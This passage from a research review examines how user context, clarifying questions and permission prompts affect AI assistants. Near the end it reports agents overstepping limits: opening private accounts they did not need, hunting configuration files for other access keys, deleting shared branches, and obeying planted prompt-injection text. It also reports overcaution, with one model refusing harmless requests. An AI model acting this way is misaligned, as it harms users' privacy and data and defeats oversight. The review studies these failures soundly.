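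*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Its real data came from 90 people whose phones logged every tap and prompted them, each time they switched apps, to say what they were trying to do. A language model summarised each person's log into a persona. Other models then predicted the person's next intention from up to 50 earlier ones, with or without the persona. In the only example with exact figures, adding the persona raised the share of cases with the right category of intention from 53.1% to 55.5%. Category predictions improved for all five models compared, but detailed descriptions of the intention improved for only two. The researchers point out that knowing someone likes shopping apps isn't enough to predict that they are looking for women's jeans.

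The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that the Act2Intention personas summarised behaviour the models could largely see already, whereas the ContextAgent personas contained facts that appeared nowhere else. The tasks also differed, and the Act2Intention models that received extra training were trained without personas. A profile's value probably depends on how much it adds to the information the assistant already has. A few stated preferences could help a lot with a new user, but a profile compiled from months of observation may add very little if the assistant already has those observations.

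More history brought similarly modest gains. When Yan and colleagues gave their models 40 past intentions instead of 10, the share of correct categories rose by about two points, from 48.6% to 50.6% for one model and from 45.2% to 47.3% for another.

| Input removed | What the model had to predict | Correct with it | Correct without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Next intent on a phone | 7.2% | 4.1% | Yang and colleagues, FingerTip 20K |
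| Type of location | Next intent on a phone | 7.2% | 6.1% | FingerTip 20K |
| Profile | Next intent on a phone | 7.2% | 6.5% | FingerTip 20K |
| 20 recent intents | Current intent, with three screenshots | 9.9% | 4.3% | FingerTip 20K |
| Three screenshots | Current intent, with 20 recent intents | 9.9% | 7.2% | FingerTip 20K |
| Hour | Next app | 54.5% | 53.2% | Yang and colleagues, MISApp |
| Kind of area | Next app | 54.5% | 53.6% | MISApp |
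| Persona | Whether to offer help | 89.4% | 77.5% | Yang and colleagues, ContextAgent |
| Persona | Category of next intention | 55.5% | 53.1% | Yan and colleagues, Act2Intention |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because naming one intent out of everything a person might do is far harder than deciding whether to offer help. None of these ablations removed a calendar or a mailbox, the streams that current assistants rely on most. The closest evidence is the email trial of the General User Model, in which giving the model a person's messages hardly changed how many of its statements were right.

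### Invented users and uneventful days

The ContextAgent result is the most striking in the table and the most likely to be inflated. People wrote 200 of the 1,000 test cases, and language models generated the rest using those as patterns. The models were told to create personas with habits or preferences "that would influence their interaction with proactive assistance", so the persona in a typical test case is relevant to the right answer by design. Most facts about a real person have no bearing on what that person needs at a given moment, and a profile inferred by software may also be wrong.

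Yang and colleagues also built a smaller set of 300 cases with real video and sound. Removing the persona cut accuracy on these cases from 85% to 74%, so the effect persists when the assistant has to interpret real footage. The problem with the personas remains, because they came from the same collection as before.

Act2Intention handles invented data more carefully. Of its 72,511 intentions, 13,149 came from real people, as did all the test cases. Ten judges who did not know which examples were real rated the real ones 4.19 out of 5 for realism and the entirely generated ones 3.55. A model trained on only the generated ones was very good at telling where one intention ended and the next began, but it was worse at describing the intentions than a model trained on real behaviour. Invented data may therefore teach a model how a day of phone use is generally structured without teaching it much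 about what people want.

Real data also have gaps, because the FingerTip participants chose which moments to record and the researchers asked them not to upload anything private. A user hiding a job interview would presumably have left out the episodes that make the message to Sam difficult. These tests therefore measure how well assistants guess the things people don't mind sharing.

How rarely people need help adds further uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant checks whether to offer help 200 times a day and the user would welcome it on five of those occasions. The assistant offers help on all five, but also on 10% of the other 195. It makes the right decision about 90% of the time, similar to the ContextAgent result, but the user gets five useful offers and about 20 unwanted ones. An assistant that never offered help would be right 97.5% of the time.

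If losing the persona raised the rate of wrong offers from 10% to 15%, the user would get about 29 unwanted offers a day instead of 20. The persona would therefore help noticeably, but even with it only one offer in five would be welcome. This problem would not show up in a benchmark where a large share of the cases call for help. To learn whether a stream makes an assistant bearable to live with, researchers would have to test it over whole ordinary days, when the user rarely needs help.

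The FingerTip scores have a related weakness. Removing the time cut the number of correct predictions by 43%, but an assistant that is wrong 93% of the time shouldn't act on its guesses anyway. The ablations also can't show whether better models would get much more out of location or a profile than GPT-4.1 did, or would need them less because they understand people better to begin with.

### Why the next stream is usually worth less

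Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz, in papers from 2008 and 2010 on personalised web search, worked out how much personal data a service should use if people care about both quality and privacy. Let A be the set of facts the service knows about a user, U(A) the benefit of knowing them, and C(A) the cost to the user's privacy. The service should choose the A that maximises

U(A) − λC(A),

where λ is the exchange rate between the two. A user with a high λ gives up a lot of quality to avoid a small loss of privacy.

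They measured the benefit as the reduction in uncertainty about which search result the user was looking for. If the facts are independent of one another once the user's goal is fixed, the assumption already made for the two Sams, this measure has diminishing returns. In symbols, if A is a smaller set contained in a larger set B, and x is a fact in neither, then

U(A + x) − U(A) ≥ U(B + x) − U(B).

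In the example of the two Sams, the assistant's uncertainty is 0.88 bits when it has only the message history. Learning whether the phone is far from the office then removes 0.10 bits on average. If the assistant has already checked the calendar, which removes 0.26 bits, location removes only another 0.06, because both are partly evidence that the user is going to miss a morning meeting.

The inequality is reversed for privacy, where each new fact tends to reduce privacy more when the service already has others to combine it with. Krause and Horvitz measured this loss largely by how easily the facts would identify one person. A postcode, date of birth or sex does little to identify someone by itself, but the three together are often enough to.

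Together, the two inequalities favour small sets. Each added fact helps less and reduces privacy more than it would have if added earlier, so a fact that isn't worth adding to a small set isn't worth adding to any larger set that contains it. Finding the best set is still difficult, because 30 possible facts make more than a billion combinations, but Krause and Horvitz gave an efficient method that provably comes close.

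They tested it on volunteers' search logs, with candidate facts such as demographics, search habits and the kinds of site a person had visited. A relatively small number of facts was enough to personalise results significantly. To find a realistic λ, they also surveyed more than a thousand people about how sensitive various facts were and how much search results would have to improve before they would share those facts. Some facts bothered people far more than others, and people minded sharing their location more as it became more precise. A service could therefore get a good part of the benefit without using the most sensitive facts.

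An ablation that removes one stream from a full set measures what that stream adds to all the others. Under diminishing returns, this is the least it could add. Location added one point to the app-prediction model that already had the hour and the last eight apps, but it might add much more for an assistant with no other inputs. If two streams overlap, removing either one may barely reduce accuracy, while removing both reduces it a lot. None of the four recent studies reports removing context streams in pairs, so their results don't show that an assistant could do without all the inputs that looked unimportant when removed one at a time.

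Returns don't always diminish, however, because some information is useful only in combination, as a door number is with a street name. The FingerTip results may show this. Three screenshots added 2.7 points when the model had the user's 20 latest intents, and 4.2 points when it had 20 intents chosen for their relevance to the moment, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

The model has a larger problem when applied to assistants that act. It measures benefit by how much uncertainty a fact removes, which was reasonable for search because a bad result wastes only a few seconds. When an assistant sends emails, some wrong guesses do far more damage than others, so U(A) would have to count the harm that each stream prevents. C(A) is also incomplete because it covers only the user's privacy and not that of Sam, whose messages the assistant reads too.

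### When there is too much to read

Extra information can make a language model's guesses worse, although an ideal reasoner could always ignore it and so would do no worse on average. Yan and colleagues compared models that predicted a user's next intention from a list of earlier intentions with models that worked from descriptions of the taps and swipes behind those intentions, which ran to as many as 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4o picked the right category in 34.5% of cases from the list and 12.0% from the descriptions. A smaller model, trained separately on each kind of input, was right in 50.0% of cases from the list and 8.5% from the descriptions.

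The two versions described the same behaviour, but the longer one gave more detail and left the model to work out what each run of taps was for before it could predict anything. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length.

*Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) tests the effect of length more directly. Its benchmark has about 29,000 cases in which language models have to tailor answers to a user and handle private information properly, with between 1,000 and 256,000 tokens of background text. A range of leading models did worse at both tasks as the text grew, so an assistant with a longer record of its user was worse at using and protecting that record.

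The paper's explanation is that attention becomes diluted. A language model gives each token in its input a weight, and the weights have to add up to one. If a single relevant token scores s points higher than each of n irrelevant ones, the standard formula gives it a weight of

eˢ / (eˢ + n).

With s = 5, the relevant token gets 13% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 0.15% among 100,000. This calculation is much simpler than a real model, which spreads the work over many layers and can learn to score relevant material higher. With s = 12, the relevant token would still get 62% of the weight among 100,000 irrelevant ones. Dilution therefore depends on how sharply a model separates relevant from irrelevant material, and newer models may well do this better. Personal records make this hard, though, because much of the irrelevant material looks like the relevant part, as when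 last month's messages to Sam about dinner closely resemble tonight's.

Choosing the most relevant parts of a user's history can improve accuracy without giving the model more to read. In one version of the FingerTip test, a second language model searched a user's whole history for the 20 past intents most relevant to the current time and place. GPT-4.1 scored 9.6% with these intents, up from 7.2% with the latest 20. This was a bigger gain than it got from either the user's profile or the type of location. GPT-4.1 still read only 20 past intents, but the system had to keep the user's whole history to choose from.

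## Acting, asking or waiting

In the earlier weekday-morning example, the assistant estimated a probability of 0.84 that "Sam" meant the manager after reading the calendar, and 0.91 after adding location. It can respond to "tell Sam I'll be late" by sending the message, asking which Sam the user means, or waiting. The right choice depends on both how likely a wrong message is and how much harm it would do.

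### LookOut

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out a rule for this choice and built it into LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message in Outlook, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then left the user alone, asked whether to help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

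The rule compares expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. If p is the probability that the user wants help, then helping is worth

p × u(help, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(help, unwanted),

and doing nothing is worth

p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted),

where each u is a number from 0 to 1 for how good that outcome is for the user. Doing nothing is better when p is low and helping is better when p is high, so at some threshold in between the two are equal. The threshold moves with the user's situation. Someone absorbed in other work loses more from unwanted help, which raises it, and someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers it.

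Asking is usually worse than doing what the user wants and better than doing something they don't want, so LookOut used two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, acted above the higher one and asked in between. Users could set both thresholds themselves, or set the utilities and let the system calculate the thresholds from them.

LookOut also limited its help when a message was unclear. If it could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. On the stalled train, an assistant following this approach would pass on "I'll be late" without guessing an arrival time. Horvitz gives no figures for how often people welcomed LookOut's offers, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning behind LookOut than for how well it worked in practice.

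### The action threshold for "tell Sam"

The rule is simpler when the user has asked for something, because help is certainly wanted and only the recipient is in doubt. Let b be the benefit of a message to the right Sam, L the loss from a message to the wrong one, and c the cost to the user of answering a question. If the assistant has the right Sam with probability p, sending is worth pb − (1 − p)L on average. Asking is worth b − c, provided the user answers correctly. Sending is therefore better only if

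pb − (1 − p)L > b − c, which rearranges to p > 1 − c/(b + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which is how confident an assistant must be in its guess before acting is better than asking. Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5, so that asking a question removes half the value of the message. If a wrong message would cause only some confusion and an apology, L might be 2, which makes the threshold 0.83. The calendar alone puts the assistant's confidence just above that. If the message would tell the manager something the user wanted to hide, L might be 20. The threshold would then be 0.98, and the assistant should ask even when it has the location too.

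These results depend heavily on c. If the user could answer with one tap, making c 0.1, the threshold would be 0.97 even for the harmless mistake, and the assistant should ask in both cases.

L is the harder number to find. An assistant that doesn't know about the job interview will treat a message mentioning Northfield as routine, set L at 2 and send it. The assistant could avoid this without searching the user's messages for secrets if it assumed a higher L for whole classes of action, such as telling any employer where an employee has been, though it would then ask some unnecessary questions.

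### When to hold off

Proactive assistance also needs the lower threshold, between staying silent and asking, because a user who has asked for nothing may not want even a question. If doing nothing is worth 0, asking is worth pb − c, because the question takes the user's attention either way and benefits them only if they wanted the help. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and L = 2, asking is better than silence when p is above c/b, or 0.5, and acting is better than asking when p is above 1 − c/L, or 0.75. With L = 20, the assistant should not act without asking unless p is above 0.975.

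An assistant can also wait and ask later. Horvitz collected timings from several LookOut users and found that they wanted to read a message before accepting help with it, and needed more time for longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. If the user ignored an offer, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) applies similar reasoning to email alerts, weighing the disruption of interrupting someone now against the harm of delay. A question about Sam can wait until the user next looks at the phone, but it's of little use after the meeting has begun.

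In a long task, the assistant also has to choose when to let the user check its work. If each of ten steps goes right 90% of the time, the whole task goes right only 35% of the time, and a user who checks at the end has to search all ten steps for the first mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where to place checks to minimise the user's total time, including the time spent confirming work, finding and correcting errors, and redoing work. They tested the schedule with 48 people supervising simulated agents. It cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The study did not test a simpler schedule, such as a check every few steps, so some of the benefit may come from checking during the task at all, rather than from the calculated placement.

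### What a stream is worth

The value of information is how much the assistant's best decision improves, on average, once it has the information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The measure applies to both sensors and questions, so it can be used to compare watching the user with asking.

The probabilities already used for the two Sams are enough to calculate it for the weekday morning. The table covers everything the calendar and the phone's location might have shown that morning, and assumes the assistant always follows the action threshold.

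| What the assistant reads | How often it asks (L = 2) | Messages to the wrong Sam (L = 2) | Average value (L = 2) | Average value (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | Always | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| History and calendar | Never | 15.5% | 0.535 | 0.50 |
| History, calendar and location | 42% of the time | 3.8% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

When L is 2, the calendar adds only 0.035. With it, the assistant never asks the user a question, but it sends about one message in six to the wrong person. Location adds another 0.14, entirely because it shows the assistant when to ask. In the original story, the phone was 40 minutes away, which only confirmed the decision to send. Had the phone been near the office, the manager's probability would have fallen to 0.63, and the assistant should have asked. The assistant can't know where the phone is before it looks, so the value of looking has to be averaged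 over both cases.

When L is 20, the assistant needs 0.98 confidence to act without asking, and nothing the two streams could show would raise its confidence above 0.94. It asks regardless of what it finds, so reading the calendar and tracking the phone add nothing. A stream is useful only if something it might show would change what the assistant does. In this example, the streams are useless when a mistake would be most harmful, because the assistant can get a better answer from the user. Stronger evidence, such as a message from the manager that morning asking where the user is, could still change what it does.

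If the assistant could not ask, perhaps because the user was driving, the calendar would be worth 0.435 when L is 2, about twelve times its value when the assistant can ask. Being able to ask therefore removes most of the reason to read the calendar. These figures do not account for any loss of privacy. If the assistant can ask and that loss is greater than 0.035, the calendar is not worth reading by itself.

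The same calculation gives the value of a question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The assistant should ask when this difference is greater than c. With only the message history and L = 2, the best action is sending to the friend, which is worth 0.1. A truthful answer raises the expected value of the best action to 1, so the question is worth 0.9, or 0.4 after subtracting c.

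Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities before deciding whether to ask. They compared this method with several alternatives, including asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed level. The tasks ranged from guessing an animal to diagnosing a disease, and a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal. In 18 of 20 settings, the method matched or beat the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each setting. One weakness of a fixed confidence level is that it doesn't account for how much more a wrong diagnosis matters than a wrong animal.

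### Whether agents ask the right questions

Asking can replace watching only if the assistant asks about the right things. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated Android phone with vague requests such as "order lunch for me today". A language model played the user and was given the user's preferences. The agent had only a log of the user's past actions on the phone, with times and places, but could ask questions.

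Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the 11 models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. It completed 34 of the 42 tasks with explicit instructions but only 38 of the 86 that depended on the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues sorted the 48 failures by hand. In 32, Sonnet acted without clarifying enough, and in 13 it satisfied only some of the user's preferences. It misread a preference in one case and had trouble operating the phone in two. Sonnet asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many but completed fewer tasks, so asking more often was not enough to improve results.

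The benchmark also had 64 tasks with no instruction, in which the agent had to decide whether to act, ask or stay silent. Claude failed 20 of these, 12 of them by intervening when it should not have.

These results suggest that reading the log was a poor substitute for asking the user, but they don't show how well questions would work without a log, because the agents always had one. The agents might also have avoided some of the 32 failures by reading the log more carefully. The user was a language model, so the questions didn't take up anyone's time.

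A harder test is whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave language models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and hid several facts that the agent could learn only by asking. Software calculated how much each fact could affect the plan, which is close to the value of asking about it. Many of the important facts were paired with a similar but unimportant one. In one task, one vehicle's 10:00 deadline for returning to the depot changes the best routes, but another vehicle's 10:40 deadline doesn't.

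Of the four models tested, one asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. In 58% of tasks, the first plan from the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could not be carried out, although the model planned almost perfectly when given every fact at the start. On most of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of what mattered. Choosing between two contacts is far easier than scheduling a fleet, but the results show that a model can use facts well without being good at choosing which ones to ask for.

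Tang and colleagues also had 19 people answer the agents' questions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the missing fact. An ordinary simulated user left out the fact in only 7% of such replies. Benchmarks with simulated users may therefore overstate how easily an agent can recover from a mistake by talking to a person.

Better reasoning about questions does seem to help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that estimates the value of a question before asking it. In one test, the agent cooked for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied between 56% and 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It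 also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. This version of the agent had read examples of other people's preferences. Without them, it only matched the agent that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions. In this test, a few good questions and some general knowledge of people helped the agent satisfy more than half of the preferences without a record of the individual user.

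The agent also asked less when the user could easily correct it afterwards. An assistant can make correction easy by showing Sam the message as a draft, where a wrong name takes a few seconds to fix. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to think.

### Opening the private account anyway

An agent that can ask the user may look up the answer instead. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 invented tasks in which asking the user, reading a public page and opening a private account all gave the same answer. In one, the agent has to book a ride after a flight and needs to know the terminal. It can ask the user, check a flight-tracking site, or open the user's travel account, which also contains passport and payment details. An agent that can read the site gains nothing by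 opening the account, and reading the site doesn't interrupt the user.

The tasks covered 11 kinds of personal information, including health, finances and precise location. The researchers tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and completed 3,300 runs per condition with each. They varied the order of the sources and described them all in the same neutral style. A run counted against the agent if the agent opened the private account at any point, even if it had also asked the user.

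| Condition | Runs in which the agent opened the private account |
|---|---|
| User available, no privacy guidance | 30% |
| The same, with an urgent request | 30% |
| User away, no privacy guidance | 45% |
| User available, instruction to protect privacy | 29% |
| User available, label on each source | 23% |
| User available, instruction and labels | 15% |

An agent that picked one of the three sources at random would open the account 33% of the time, or 50% when the user is away and only the other two remain. The models averaged 30% and 45%, only a little lower, so without guidance they barely seemed, as a group, to avoid the private source.

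When the user was available, the models differed a lot in how often they opened the account. Gemma 4 did so in 45% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 10%. But gpt-oss-120b mostly relied on the user, asking them without consulting any other source in 58% of runs. When the user was away, it opened the account in 42% of runs, and every model was between 42% and 49%, even though the public page still had the answer. Urgency made no difference, possibly because every source responded instantly.

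The instruction was to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source that would do. By itself it barely changed the average, and one model opened the account slightly more often. The labels rated asking as "minimal", the public page as "low" and the account as "extreme". With labels alone, the agents still opened a source marked "extreme" in nearly a quarter of runs. Combining the instruction with the labels halved the original rate and was the most effective option for every model. Plausibly, the instruction gave the agents a reason to care about intrusiveness and the labels let them identify the intrusive sources, but Biéchy and colleagues point out that their results can't confirm this.

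Even with both, about one run in seven opened the account unnecessarily. The researchers tested the guidance only while the user was available, so it may work less well when the user is away and the assistant is more likely to open the account. They did not test the commercial assistants that people connect to their real accounts, which may behave differently.

### Approval fatigue

The best case against asking is that people stop paying attention to the questions. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent rejected 3% of requests for permission to run a command, but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

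Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was explaining why it had made that check the default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

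Other evidence from software work is similar. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files. The user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them, and in 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

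Fatigue undermines the action threshold, which assumed that the user always answers correctly. Suppose the assistant shows its best guess and asks for approval, and the user notices a wrong guess with probability r. The prompt is worth its cost only if

r(1 − p)(b + L) > c.

If r is 1, this is the original threshold. With L = 20 and p = 0.91, the user has to catch a little over a quarter of the assistant's mistakes for the prompt to be worthwhile. A user who caught 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, would be better off without the prompt. A reflexive click is less of a burden than the 0.5 assumed here, but it gives almost no protection.

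Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to restore attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent handling everyday tasks such as email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

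The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made people feel safer, but the groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause.

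### Questions that people still read

Anthropic's figures for plans suggest that people are still willing to object to some things. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes what the agent will do in terms the user can judge, whereas a single command often means little out of context. Part of the difference may be that plans need changing more often than commands do, so the 39% doesn't measure attention alone.

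Another advantage of asking "Which Sam?" rather than requesting permission is that the user can't answer with a reflexive "yes". They have to supply a fact they already know, which is easier than checking the assistant's work for mistakes. The studies of fatigue concern approvals, so they are weaker evidence against questions like this. People would probably tire of these questions too if there were enough of them, and pre-selecting the likelier Sam would encourage users to accept the suggestion without thinking.

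When an assistant must ask for approval, the information in its prompt makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people approved or denied an agent's actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send a file that it built from the raw invoices, although the recipient and file name both look fine.

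People approved 55% of the forbidden actions when the prompt was bare, 43% when it gave the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also showed the original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They approved 24% when the prompt organised the same information around the consequence, stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The drop from 33% to 24% is small enough to be chance, but the full drop from 55% to 24% is large.

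The better prompts also took more work. People rated the consequence version considerably more demanding than the bare prompt, and their median decision took 33 seconds rather than 16. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions, 86% compared with 92%. Asking for half a minute of concentration before every message would be impractical, so prompts like these make sense mainly for actions that are harmful and hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could reverse the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists flagging irreversible actions and reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives to a plain yes or no.

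The user on the stalled train never stated a restriction for a prompt to repeat, but the prompt could still state the consequence: "This tells Sam, your manager, that you are on your way back from Northfield." The user would probably notice the problem at once, even if the assistant knew nothing about the interview.

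## Harmful errors that more context could prevent

How much harm an assistant could prevent by watching its user more depends on why it makes mistakes. Extra context can prevent a harmful action only if the assistant lacked a fact about the user, the user's data contained that fact, and knowing it would have changed what the assistant did. A user who reads a clear prompt before a harmful action can stop it whatever the cause.

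### Five causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's internal log of misbehavior by its coding agent. It gives four reasons for dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes about what an action will affect, prompt injection (text planted in something the agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions), and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. The list has no separate category for misunderstanding the request or for slips such as pressing the wrong button. Knowing the user might well help with misunderstandings but not with slips, so the table below separates them. It leaves out the misaligned model because knowing the user better would not restrain it.

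| Cause | Example | What the agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess about what the user wants | Asked to "cancel my job", it picks the program with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tries to delete it | To know which program the user meant |
| Going beyond what the user authorised | When a log-in fails, it searches configuration files for other access keys | Permission |
| Misjudging consequences | It mistakes a resource that other people share for a test copy | Facts about the resource |
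| Obeying planted text | A file contains an instruction to send private settings to a web address, and it complies | To recognise an outsider's instruction |
| Malfunction | It clicks "Delete" instead of "Save", although it knows the user wants to keep the file | Better control of the screen |

The malfunction example comes from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Anthropic. The cancelled job resembles the problem of the two Sams, and a record of what the user had started that day would probably have prevented it. The user's data would seldom help with the other examples. The user's goal was already clear when the agent went looking for access keys, for instance. The data can sometimes help an agent predict the consequences of an action, because some of them depend on the user. A dish with nuts is harmless unless the person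 eating it has an allergy.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent misread its user's intent or failed for another reason. One user asked Anthropic's agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic attributes such deletions both to overeagerness and to a misinterpreted instruction, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Jones and colleagues distinguish misread intent from malfunction by looking at the reasoning an agent writes down as it works. In one of their cases, an agent that had to create a restricted account on a computer switched on password log-ins for the whole system because it misread this as part of the task. They call written reasoning an imperfect guide, and outsiders don't have access to it for most real incidents.

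The share of harmful errors that an extra data stream prevents is roughly

m × f × u,

where m is the share that come from a missing fact about the user, f is how often the stream supplies that fact, and u is how often the assistant then uses it correctly. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that half of all harmful errors come from a missing fact, the stream supplies the fact half the time, and the assistant uses it properly four times in five. The stream would then prevent 20% of harmful errors, before counting any new ones it caused.

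### Advice that is safe for most people

The strongest evidence that knowing the user prevents harm comes from studies of AI advice, not AI actions. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anybody might ask. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

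Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once after seeing a particular user's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability, and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable. The judge rated the same answers each time, so the two-point drop shows how much risk we can miss by rating answers only for a generic user. It doesn't yet show that the models would have given better advice if they had known more about the user.

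A second experiment tested that by adding one, three or five facts about the user to the question, such as income or debts. The answers for the most vulnerable users improved from 3 to almost 4, while those for the least vulnerable, which were already safe, hardly changed. A few facts therefore closed nearly half the gap between 3 and the generic rating of 5. The researchers didn't give the models all 14 facts in each profile, so it's unclear whether the rest would have closed the gap completely.

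The researchers chose the facts in two ways. Professionals ranked them by how much they mattered for safe advice, and regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. Facts chosen either way improved the answers by about the same amount, because the two rankings were nearly the same. On average, their top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for finance. If people mention what they say they would, an assistant could learn most of the useful facts about a vulnerable user from the request, without monitoring. That seems less likely when the user asks the assistant to act. Somebody telling an assistant to book a holiday probably won't mention their debt, though they probably would when asking how to get out of it.

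These scores depend on a language model's judgement, which Kempermann and colleagues did not check against experts. They consider the direction of the effect more reliable than its size. That seems right, because the direction was the same for all three models in both fields.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found a similar pattern with pictures. They built on a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which showed that language models systematically put some users at risk when they ignore personal circumstances. The newer study tested eight models on 5,181 scenarios. Each scenario paired a photo and a question with a user profile that made the obvious answer risky, such as a nut allergy when the question was about food. Without the profile, no model averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of 12 subject areas. Every model improved substantially when given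 the profile.

Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the researchers designed the profiles to make ordinary advice unsafe and because one of the five parts of the score was whether the advice suited the individual, which is hard to do for a stranger. The more useful result may be that the models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases when they could have asked for the missing information.

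Sun and colleagues also trained a small monitor to predict, from the photo and question alone, when a model should hold back and ask for more information. Given one case where the model should hold back and one where it shouldn't, the monitor ranked them correctly about 98% of the time. The test used the researchers' own benchmark, and real requests are probably less clear-cut. Still, an assistant that knows nothing about the user may be able to recognise that it is missing an important fact.

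### Facts that models had and ignored

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests u, the chance that a model uses a fact once it has it. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, has 1,507 requests that are risky for the particular user making them. In one example, a pregnant woman wants to buy beer. Eighteen models received these requests along with the user's medical condition or criminal record, and a model passed if it refused.

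On average, the 18 models refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. Three of them were filters built to classify harmful text rather than assist anyone, but the average without them is still only 21.3%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the risky requests, but it also refused about 30% of the same kinds of request from people for whom they were harmless. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering improved their safety, and the newer models that have since replaced them may well do better. The results still show that a fact in a user's profile can prevent a harmful error only if the model connects it to the request.

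But refusal is a questionable measure of success. In one of the scenarios, a person with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. The purchase might be bad for them, but they asked for it, so making it would not be a mistake about their intent. Users who shared their medical records to avoid dangerous mistakes might not expect the assistant to block their purchases. In another scenario, somebody with a conviction for arson asks how to start a fire quickly, and a refusal protects other people from the user. A warning or a question might often be better than either fulfilling the request or refusing it, but In and colleagues sorted every response into "refuse" or "fulfil".

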